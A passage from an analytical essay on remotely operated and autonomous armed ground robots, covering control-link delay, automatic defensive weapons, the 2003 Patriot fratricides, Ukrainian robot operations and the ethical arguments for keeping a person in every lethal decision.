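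These calculations assume that the operator is looking for a reason to stop. An operator who has just decided to shoot and is concentrating on keeping the reticle on the target will probably take longer than half a second to notice a woman at the edge of the screen. A soldier at the scene may be concentrating just as hard, but has a wider view.

### Experiments on delay

Researchers have studied how command delay affects driving much more than how it affects shooting. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down and strayed farther from the route. The first statistically significant drop from one step to the next,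 in both speed and accuracy, came between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

That result does not show that a 200-millisecond delay is safe, because a comparison of only ten drivers could have missed a small loss at each of the earlier steps. The drivers' brain activity had already changed between 100 and 200 milliseconds in a way that usually goes with greater mental effort, so they may have been working harder to perform as well. That matters for an armed robot because an operator who is compensating for delay has less attention left for watching the target's hands. The researchers suggested a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, which seems high given that accuracy had clearly suffered by 300.

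Other limits vary widely. Provost and colleagues cite a study of multiplayer games in which performance started to fall at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable after 500, and another study that recommended no more than 170. Cauchi and colleagues give 100 to 150 milliseconds as the usual target for remote driving, but call their own system viable at about 160 to 180, which doesn't include the delay in sending the command. They note that people cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing. An operator can learn to aim a fixed distance ahead of a moving target, but not if the distance changes from one second to the next.

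*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) isolated the effect of delay by replacing the human driver with software that always responded in the same way. The software kept a simulated car in its lane at six levels of delay, with 30 runs at each. Three levels slowed only the video. Two more kept the slower video and also raised the command delay from about 10 milliseconds to roughly 80 and 110, to show the effect of command delay alone. As the title indicates, performance did not decline in a straight line as delay increased, so a designer cannot test a robot at two delays and assume that performance changes evenly between them.

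Aiming is harder than driving in one respect, because a shot has to be right at a single instant. In the closest well-known experiment, reported in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had eight people use a computer mouse to move a cursor onto targets of different sizes, with delays of up to 225 milliseconds. At the longest delay, they took 64 per cent more time than at the shortest and missed about three times as often. The targets stood still and the participants were not under fire, so a soldier in combat would probably do worse.

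### What software can restore

Software can restore much of the lost accuracy, in one approach by predicting what the operator cannot yet see. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, a 2022 paper on this method, describes tests in which nine people drove a vehicle remotely with a delay, guided by a predicted path. Each did 11 tasks in random order, three times. A run did not count if the vehicle left the road for five seconds, rolled over or averaged less than 18 kilometres per hour, so the results exclude some of the worst failures that delay can cause.

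Prediction works for driving because a heavy vehicle cannot change course much in half a second and the road does not move. It also works for aiming at someone running in a straight line. It fails when the person stops, turns or drops a weapon, which are the changes that matter most in deciding whether to shoot.

Automatic tracking is the better remedy for the delay in aiming. Software on the robot gets the camera's images before they cross the link, so it can keep the gun on a moving target without waiting for the operator. The Army's Armaments Center has adapted a fire-control system called Gunslinger, originally for a reconnaissance aircraft, to do this. According to DoD ManTech, it lets a remote weapon station hit small moving drones while its own vehicle is driving. The robot's mount also reduces errors. Staff Sergeant Santiago Tordillos, who worked on SWORDS, said in the Los Angeles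 Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* that a stable platform and electronic firing eliminated most of the errors a soldier makes when shooting by hand.

A gun that tracks its target still fires on a decision the operator made earlier. It may hit a man in the chest half a second after he has thrown down his rifle. Without tracking, the delay would have made the gun miss him if he was moving.

Software can also stop the gun, and could do so faster than either the operator or a soldier on the spot. With the Luxembourg car's camera, a program on the robot could receive a picture of raised hands after about 120 milliseconds. If the program took another 100 milliseconds to recognise them and the gun took 70 to stop, firing would end in about 0.3 seconds, after three more rounds instead of nine. The human-in-the-loop requirement permits such a program. It would sometimes stop the gun by mistake,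 perhaps when a fighter raised his arms to throw a grenade, so its designers would have to decide how often soldiers could tolerate that.

### Threats faster than a person

Some weapons arrive too quickly for a person to approve each attempt to stop them. The time a crew has to respond depends on where its sensors first detect the threat. The times below come from simple arithmetic using typical speeds.

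| Threat | Typical speed | Distance at detection | Time until it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 250 metres per second | 100 metres | 0.4 seconds |
| Anti-tank missile | 250 metres per second | 2 kilometres | 8 seconds |
| Small attack drone | 30 metres per second | 300 metres | 10 seconds |
| Mortar shell | Varies during flight | Launch, 3 kilometres away | About 25 seconds |
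| Anti-ship missile just above the waves | 300 metres per second | 25 kilometres | About 80 seconds |

A rocket-propelled grenade arrives in half the time a remote operator needs for the simplest reaction, and a crew inside the vehicle would react little faster. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, which the US Army has fitted to some of its Abrams tanks, therefore work automatically. Radar panels detect the grenade, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. The crew decides whether to switch the system on, based partly on whether soldiers or civilians are close enough for the fragments to hit them.

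Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships, leaves its crew more time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes more than a minute to reach the ship after it comes over the horizon. But the gun has a range of only about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in five seconds and a supersonic missile in less than two. Phalanx can therefore search, track and fire by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. The crew has time to decide whether the ship is under attack and whether friendly aircraft are near, but not to aim or approve each burst.

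People can make that earlier decision badly. During an exercise in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement zone.

Mortar shells and single drones usually leave enough time for a person to take part. Suppose a drone is 300 metres away and will arrive in ten seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to look at the radar track, check it against friendly aircraft and approve the shot, the gun still has five seconds to fire. Speed alone does not justify removing the operator in these cases, but the number of targets can. Twenty drones arriving together would need 100 seconds of attention in the same ten seconds. Ten operators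 could share the work, but an infantry platoon probably could not spare that many people.

Commanders are under growing pressure to put such guns into service. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a memo of 5 November in which the defense secretary called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time". Officials must now record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The delays he meant occur in offices and last months, not milliseconds. Approving a gun too hastily is also risky, but the memo requires officials to record only the risk of waiting.

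### The directive's exception for urgent defence

Directive 3000.09 allows for speed by exempting some defensive weapons from its senior review. The exemption that fits Phalanx and Trophy covers operator-supervised weapons that select and attack "materiel targets" (equipment) for local defence. The weapon must be used to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for an operator to handle. It must also protect an occupied installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft.

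A separate paragraph exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles". So a deployed robot like MAARS could carry a gun that shot down drones by itself, under an operator's supervision, without senior approval.

The Department of Defense wrote this paragraph more broadly than the one for crewed vehicles. It doesn't require the attack to be urgent or massive, and it omits the word "local". The flow chart that officials use to apply the directive shows the same difference. Suppose a robot's software detected an enemy truck a kilometre away that might be carrying anti-tank missiles. An official could argue that destroying the truck would defend the robot, even though no missile had been fired and the strike would kill the driver.

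The exemption for unmanned vehicles is hard to justify, because the case for automatic defence is weaker when nobody is aboard. The crew of an Abrams may die if Trophy waits for approval, whereas if a robot waits, the only loss may be the robot. Soldiers near the robot could depend on it for protection, but the exemption does not require anyone to be near it. If urgency is the reason for the exemption, the paragraph on unmanned vehicles ought to mention it.

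The exemption would let a robot automatically shoot down a grenade but not then shoot the man who fired it. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests and allow appropriate human judgment. Officials must document that a weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon for other purposes without the approval it was exempted from. Tan lists available time among the factors that affect how much human judgment is appropriate, which suggests that a faster threat may also reduce the judgment required of exempt weapons.

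Speed also makes it hard to meet the definition of supervision, which requires that operators be able to end an attack in time. Nobody can end an engagement that takes only 0.4 seconds. The supervisor can only switch the system off before the next engagement, and a supervisor who works by radio has to see the mistake before doing so.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot missile crews used this kind of supervision during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They could approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. In less than two weeks, their batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

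On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming for them and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry found several causes: the aircraft's electronic identification signal was not working, the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not check with their headquarters.

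The crew had about a minute to decide, which is 75 times the delay budget for one shot and not short by the standards of air defence. But they had only the radar picture and the software's label to go on, so there was nothing more they could do with the time. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. If the label had been correct, however, waiting would have killed them.

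The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not order anyone to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired at the false target as soon as they were ready.

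The two fatal cases were different failures. A person decided to fire at the Tornado on bad evidence, with no way to check it, whereas by Scharre's account nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18. A strict rule requiring a person to approve each launch would have addressed only the second case, and might not have prevented it, because the crew there also believed a missile was coming. Faster radios would have helped the Tornado's crew only if someone at the other end had known where the allied aircraft were.

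In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, of which Patriots engaged nine. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, with some 60 Patriot units on the ground. The task force reasoned that with so many chances for a mistake, even a very unlikely error was going to happen.

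The same calculation would apply to guns that defend robots against drones, if armies deployed many of these guns where many aircraft fly. The directive's rule that such guns may target only equipment would not protect the crew of a low-flying helicopter.

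## How armed ground robots are controlled in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers use armed ground robots against an enemy that jams radios and hunts the robots from the air, conditions that were absent at Fort Benning in 2013. Such machines had not been used on a large scale since the Second World War. In the cases with the most published detail, people apparently still chose the targets and fired the weapons. Most of that detail comes from the units that use the robots and the companies that sell them.

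### Missions and attacks

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 25,143 ground-robot missions in August 2026, more than three times January's 7,511. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, an article from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the total for January through August at 111,377. Most of the robots carried ammunition, food and water to the front or brought wounded soldiers back.

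The outlet reports only "dozens" of assaults by robots with gun turrets and gives no dates. Even if there were 99, all in those eight months, they would make up less than one in a thousand missions. Armed missions of every kind must make up a larger share, because robots also stand guard with machine guns and carry explosives into Russian positions, but the published totals do not list these separately. The total may not include attacks at all, since *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, describes all of August's 25,000 missions as supply and evacuation and mentions strikes separately.

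The mission totals also leave out losses. In July a Russian artillery officer claimed in RT's *Боец Амур* (2026) that his side had destroyed 40 to 50 supply robots in two weeks near Lyman, in Donetsk region. He was speaking to Russian state media and had good reason to exaggerate, but some robots certainly don't come back.

Claims about what the robots achieve also need care. In September and October 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman in an operation called Vivaldi. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps's strike-robot unit, NC13, credited robots with up to 80 per cent of the supply work and 90 per cent of the evacuations, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, gave more credit to the infantry, who rode in on armoured trucks and held the ground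 after robots had cleared mines and blown up bunkers. Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*, reported that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought the advance depended on Ukraine first suppressing Russia's drones.

Some of the Vivaldi robots were weapons. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) described robots that fired two grenade launchers at a Russian position and then exploded inside the shelter. An operator who sets off such a charge has decided to kill whoever is inside, but may never have seen them. A soldier who throws a grenade into a dugout may not have seen the people inside either, but he may at least hear someone shout that they surrender.

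### The machine gun at the crossroads

In the best-known Ukrainian case, a robot reportedly held a crossroads for 45 days in the summer of 2025. NC13 operated it in place of an infantry team. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a 12.7 mm Browning heavy machine gun.

Nearly every account goes back to the same people. Zinkevych, whose call sign is Makar, first told the story in an interview with the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The corps repeated it on Telegram on 22 December with a video, according to Ukranews' *AFU ground drone with machine gun holds position*. The video shows the robot firing in a tree line, but the corps did not say where, so outsiders would struggle to check the claim that the robot stopped every Russian attempt to get through.

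The robot held the crossroads in shifts, but two accounts of their length are hard to reconcile. It drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, says it held the line "two days at a time". On either account, something else must have covered the crossroads between shifts.

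Aerial drones probably found many of the targets. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that they watched the area continuously, spotted Russian movement and sent targeting data to the robot's operator in real time. The operator was about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). That is about ten times the maximum distance from which a MAARS can be operated.

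None of these accounts identifies the communications link between the operator and the robot. DevDroid advertises radio control and a radius of up to 24 kilometres, according to 112.ua, but radio between two low antennas rarely works across 10 kilometres of trees and buildings. The crew probably used a relay or a satellite terminal. DevDroid also advertises some AI for driving, but nothing in the reports suggests that software chose targets or fired the weapon.

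A drone crew helped find the targets, and the operator controlled the gun. This arrangement can meet the human-in-the-loop requirement, and it improves on MAARS in one way, because an overhead camera can show who is behind a wall. It is less clear what the operator saw before each burst. The robot's job included suppressive fire, which soldiers use to keep an enemy under cover, often without a visible person to aim at. An operator who fires into a tree line because a drone crew has just watched three men enter it is making a lethal decision on good evidence. If he is still firing there half an hour later, he is shooting at a place rather than at people known to be there, and one of the three may be trying to surrender.

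### The attack near Dobropillya

An attacking robot has to find people, whereas a guard robot can wait for them to approach. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. Drone operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

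This was probably the attack by the 33rd Assault Regiment that РБК-Україна's *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом* (2026) reported on 17 July. That report mentions only one ground robot, also a Droid TW 12.7, so either one report gives the wrong number of robots or there were two similar attacks.

According to Noone, the operators carried out the killings, not the machines' software. He did not report how far away the operators were, how many people controlled the five machines, or which machine killed whom. The operators evidently knew the squad was in the buildings. It is unknown whether they could see each man when they fired, or whether any of the five men tried to surrender. Soldiers in a building surrounded by machines may not know how to surrender to them, even when a person is watching through the camera.

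The link in this case was Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink was "not impervious" to jamming, but that its ability to switch rapidly between high frequencies had made operations like this possible. Ordinary radio links had been easier to jam and had not held up as well. No break in contact appears in the account of the attack, and if one occurred, it did not stop the attack.

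### Why 28 robots failed near Lyman

On 6 November 2026 Ukrainian media picked up reports from Russian Telegram channels of a far bigger attack by the 3rd Army Corps near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists 28 robots: two with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, 18 with a pair of AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight with explosives to set off in Russian positions. The channels had video and said Russian forces had repelled the attack. Ukraine had not confirmed it a day later, according to *Ukrajinská armáda nasadila poblíž Limanu bojové roboty* (2026) on the Czech website První zprávy.

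The assault seems to have been new in scale, but 24 Канал's claim that it was the first by robots alone is doubtful. The same article describes an attack with three robots in May, in which one distracted the Russians while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

According to the Russian bloggers quoted in 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), reconnaissance spotted the robots on the way. Russian crews then hit them with bomb-dropping drones and FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using the drone's camera. Axe (2026) accepted in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones had won, but thought this would matter little because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

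Ukrainian operators controlled the 28 robots remotely. The reports do not give the number of operators, how far away they were or what communication link they used. 24 Канал named jamming as the main obstacle to more attacks of this kind and recommended fibre-optic links or some use of AI, but it did not report that jamming stopped this attack. Jamming may have helped stop it, because a jammed robot that halts in a field is an easy target for a drone.

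Nobody has reported that the attack failed because people were slow to approve shots. The 18 robots armed with AT4s carried 36 of these single-shot weapons between them, so the operators never had to make many firing decisions at once. Letting the robots choose which Russian soldiers to shoot would not have protected the robots from diving drones. An automatic anti-drone gun might have, and the human-in-the-loop requirement already permits one.

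Another of the corps's tactics, "Griffon", comes closer to breaking the requirement. Heavy six-rotor drones lower ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to 24 Канал and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. 24 Канал adds that the robots then advance "autonomously" towards assigned targets. The word may be loose, and on its face it covers only driving. But if a robot drove itself to a bunker that a person had chosen, perhaps hours earlier, and exploded without anybody looking first, nobody would have checked whether the people inside were still soldiers able to fight. 24 Канал's article does not explain who sets off the charge.

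### A supply run without a driver

Ukrainian units have published much more about robots that drive themselves. In October 2026 the Lava Regiment, part of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector. Militarnyi, citing the regiment, reported in *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) that software drove 93 per cent of the way and an operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres.

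Another robot had first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a 3D model of the ground. The supply robot followed that model while its cameras picked out the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each stretch, but the software chose each manoeuvre, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

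The method works only on roads that someone has already driven a robot down, and shelling can change the ground after the scan. Neither the regiment nor the software company, Apex AI, seems to have explained why the operator had to take over for 1.4 kilometres, which would be the most useful thing to know about the test.

The run involved no shooting, so nobody had to make a lethal decision. It shows how much a robot can do over a poor link without permission to fire. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator was changing from a driver into a dispatcher, and that one person should eventually supervise several vehicles. The software also makes the robots less dependent on an unbroken connection, including one through Starlink.

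The regiment plans to extend the software to evacuation and then to combat tasks, according to 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026). A robot could drive a machine gun to a crossroads by itself and still wait for an operator to fire it. Dividing one dispatcher's attention among several armed robots would be harder. A person supervising five supply robots can let four keep driving while dealing with the fifth. If five armed robots meet Russian soldiers at once, four must hold their fire until the operator can attend to them, or the unit needs more operators.

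### Ukrainian views on firing without approval

In the reports on these cases, no Ukrainian commander, manufacturer or official asks for ground robots that fire without approval, and none rules them out. When they talk about autonomy, they mean driving. Kopach discussed routes and workload, and DevDroid advertises its AI for movement.

The government's ambitions are broader but vague. Noone reported that the military, announcing a competition for new robot designs, said it aimed to "maximise the automation of the front lines and reduce risks to military personnel". An AI-generated picture with the announcement showed robots firing at human-shaped targets, but this does not establish a policy on lethal decisions.

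Tollast, an outside analyst, expected the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy for ground robots and thought they would "probably crack the problem at scale". But Noone thought it might take some time, because even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up earth between the lines. He also wrote that aerial drones on both sides are increasingly fully autonomous. An army that lets software choose targets for aerial drones may soon accept the same software on ground robots.

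A Ukrainian National Guard officer said in August that robots could not replace assault troops, because a robot carrying mines could blow up a Russian position but could not clear a building, according to 24 Канал's *У нас идет окопно-блиндажная война* (2026).

Civilians sometimes come near the robots. In October the Interior Ministry reported that a local man had cleared obstacles from the path of a National Guard robot during a front-line mission (NV, *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone*, 2026). A robot permitted to shoot anyone in that zone could have killed him.

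### Russian ground robots

Both armies use ground robots mainly for supply and evacuation, and much less has been published about Russia's armed robots than about Ukraine's. According to the website První zprávy, Russian forces used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers to support assaults near Avdiivka in March 2024 and later fielded armed models called Kurier and Impuls. The site reported that no Russian attack with several dozen robots at once had been confirmed. It is a weak source, and it does not report who fired the weapons or how the operators stayed in contact with the robots.

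Russia has the worse connection because Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals in February 2026, leaving Russian operators with radio, fibre or another satellite service. Tollast told Noone that Russia was working with China on ways to block Ukraine's use of Starlink without the expensive truck-sized jammers that Ukrainian drones keep destroying. He thought Ukraine's advantage might not last.

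None of these reports describes a Russian ground robot choosing a person and firing by itself. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because soldiers being shot at cannot tell whether an operator or a program fired the gun, and the Russian army has little reason to announce it.

### Whether the robots needed to fire by themselves

| Case | Who fired | Operator's distance | Link | What software did alone | When the link failed |
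| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossroads, 2025 | Operator, with help from drone crews | About 10 km | Not reported | Perhaps some driving | Not reported |
| Dobropillya | Operators | Not reported | Starlink | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lyman, 28 robots | Operators, as far as reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kharkiv supply run | Nobody | Not reported | Probably Starlink | Drove 18.6 km | Not reported |

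The last column, which matters most for autonomous fire, is empty. The usual military argument for letting a robot shoot by itself is about times when its operator cannot reach it, and these reports do not describe any such case.

The lack of reported link failures is unsurprising, because each side publishes videos of its own successes. The reports of the three successes came from the Ukrainian side, and the report of the one failure came from the Russians who stopped the robot. A robot that lost contact at a crossroads and sat there while Russian soldiers walked past would produce no video worth posting. Other outcomes are also unclear. In July Ukraine dropped a machine-gun robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast, and more than two months later Noone could not establish what had happened to it.

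Still, the crossroads and Dobropillya are evidence against the strongest claim for autonomous fire, that an armed robot is useless in a modern war unless it can shoot without human approval. If the accounts are even roughly true, distant operators kept enough control of their robots to hold ground and to attack. This evidence does not test the weaker claim that such robots would win more often if they could fire on their own. In both cases the army had aerial drones overhead, and in at least one it relied on a satellite network that a private company could switch off.

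To settle the matter, an army would have to publish how often its armed robots lost contact within sight of the enemy, for how long, and what happened next. A Russian researcher's 2018 count of 19 breaks in the Uran-9's control link in Syria comes closer to this than any published account of these four missions.

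## The argument for requiring a person to make every lethal decision

Operators in Ukraine have apparently chosen their robots' targets from kilometres away, so the human-in-the-loop requirement looks workable in at least some battles. An army still needs a reason to follow the rule when it is inconvenient. The usual reasons fit into an argument with four premises:

1. Lawful killing takes judgment about context, such as whether somebody is surrendering, wounded or a civilian, and whether harm to civilians would be excessive. Machines lack that judgment.
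2. Somebody must be answerable for every death in war, and nobody can fairly answer for a death that a machine chose.
3. A machine that chooses whom to kill violates that person's dignity.
4. A person in the loop really exercises judgment.

If all four are true, a person ought to make every lethal decision. The rule would achieve little if the fourth were false, because an operator who approves whatever the software proposes protects nobody.

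Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged the killing legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro is a philosopher and campaigner who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The committee said in its first statement that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

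### Premise 1: judgment of context

Asaro argues that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgment, because somebody has to tell fighters from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more tentative in a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes. He called programming a machine to follow the law a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible", but allowed that engineers might program a robot to behave more ethically and far more cautiously than a human.

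Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, based the main objection on that possibility. A soldier under fire may shoot at a movement in a window because waiting could get him killed, or because he is exhausted or angry about a dead friend. A robot can wait, since the army loses only a machine if the movement turns out to be a gunman. Arkin proposed software that would check each planned shot against the law of war and block the unlawful ones. He argues that robots only need to do better than soldiers, even if they still make mistakes.

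Soldiers do not always treat non-combatants well. Shay reports an anonymous 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq. Only about 40 per cent agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property, and only 40 per cent of the Marines and 55 per cent of the soldiers would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing one. Arkin has cited the survey as a reason to develop ethical robots, but Shay took it as a reason to keep armed robots away from soldiers, because a robot distances them further from what they do.

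Well-meaning people also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Much of the older writing about what machines cannot do is out of date. *With Great Power, Comes Great Responsibility* (Golebiewski, 2013) retells a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. In the example, the soldier would understand the scene, but a robot would detect armed people and somebody running, and attack. In 2010 Shay could fairly call Arkin's work theoretical and write that no robot could apply an idea like "enemy combatant". Today's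 general-purpose AI models can identify, from a clear picture of the scene in the example, that the woman is probably a mother and the guns are probably toys. Software can also recognise the usual signs of surrender.

A robot does not always get a clear picture, though. Its camera may be muddy, the light may be poor, or a wall may half hide the wounded man. Enemies will study the software and try to fool it, and researchers have fooled image-recognition programs with patterns that would not confuse a person. Armies have published very little about how well such software distinguishes fighters from civilians in real combat, so neither Arkin's supporters nor his critics can settle the question with field data.

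Proportionality is a different kind of problem because better cameras cannot solve it. Suppose an attack on a bridge would probably kill four civilians and delay an enemy brigade by a day. AI could estimate the deaths and the delay, and could even suggest whether the delay is worth four lives, but somebody, usually the commander who plans the attack, has to decide how much weight to give each.

A defender of the requirement can accept most of Arkin's claims about restraint, because the requirement already lets software refuse a shot. If Aegis had blocked the missiles whenever it identified an aircraft as civilian, and the crew couldn't override it, the airliner would have survived. To justify removing the operator, Arkin would also have to show that the operator makes careful software perform worse.

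In the earlier example, 300 civilians cross a guarded zone in an hour, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a fighter. Without an operator, the robot would shoot three of them. An operator who checked each proposed target and caught two of every three mistakes would cut that to one. If the operator can only refuse shots, even one who caught no mistakes would not directly raise the number above three. Requiring an operator could still raise it indirectly, if designers accepted less careful software because they expected a person to check it.

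People and software also tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch the other's. A thousand tired operators would make many mistakes, but probably not all the same one. A thousand robots running the same software would all have the same flaw. If the software misidentified a local farm tool as a rocket launcher, every robot in the region might shoot farmers until somebody noticed.

The claim that machines lack judgment is getting weaker as AI improves, and a rule based on that claim alone might one day have to be dropped. The argument for having both a person and a machine judge each decision is stronger, because it fails only if the person no longer adds anything.

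### Premise 2: somebody to answer for each death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Without any malfunction, the software registers the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try when the software makes the decision.

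Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be blamed for the massacre. The programmers built a machine that learns and makes its own choices, so they could not have predicted what it would do, and they may have warned the buyer about the risk. The commander ordered the mission but not the massacre. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon would be unethical. He thought people at least owe it to their enemies to have somebody accept responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing.

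This "responsibility gap" is clearest for the kind of machine Sparrow had in mind, one that forms and revises its own aims. A robot that only compares camera images with the category "armed man" is closer to a land mine, and the commander who switches it on is easier to blame. Modern AI falls between the two. Its makers train it on examples instead of writing out every rule, so even they cannot always predict or explain what it does, whether or not it has aims of its own.

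The obvious objection is that the commander remains responsible for using the weapon, since officers already answer for things they don't fully control. A reader who commented on Golebiewski's essay gave the example of military dogs, which can use limited force against people without a handler's direct intervention. The reader argued that the dog is legally a weapon that its handler employs. An army could treat a robot the same way, though a dog's bite is seldom fatal and its handler is usually close enough to pull it off.

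Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They think a person of high enough standing could accept that responsibility in advance, with a "blank check" for whatever the robots do. A general, for example, might accept responsibility for a whole battalion of robots.

Lawyers have looked for less sweeping solutions. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might apply. One is command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It fits robots badly because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one. A court could more easily convict a commander of recklessness for switching on a machine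 he knew was unreliable.

If a general agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever an armed robot does, the relatives of a young man it kills know whom to hold responsible, but they learn little about why he died. The general can tell them only that the software put their son in a certain category, and he may never have heard of the place where it happened. It is also somewhat unfair to punish the general for an error he could not have foreseen, even if he agreed to it, and a sensible general might agree only because he did not expect to be punished.

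Much of Sparrow's responsibility gap can still be closed without having a person decide every shot. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. A commander who has seen honest test results, knows the ground and sets narrow limits can fairly be held responsible for the decision to use a robot there, including the known risk of error. The premise that somebody must answer for each death is right, but it does not require that person to have chosen each one.

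### Premise 3: dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object on grounds of human dignity even to a robot that never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the organisation's law blog, collects several statements of this view. Asaro wants a prohibition partly to preserve human dignity. Human Rights Watch considers machines that make life-or-death decisions incompatible with human dignity. Christof Heyns, formerly the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called the use of force by robots in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

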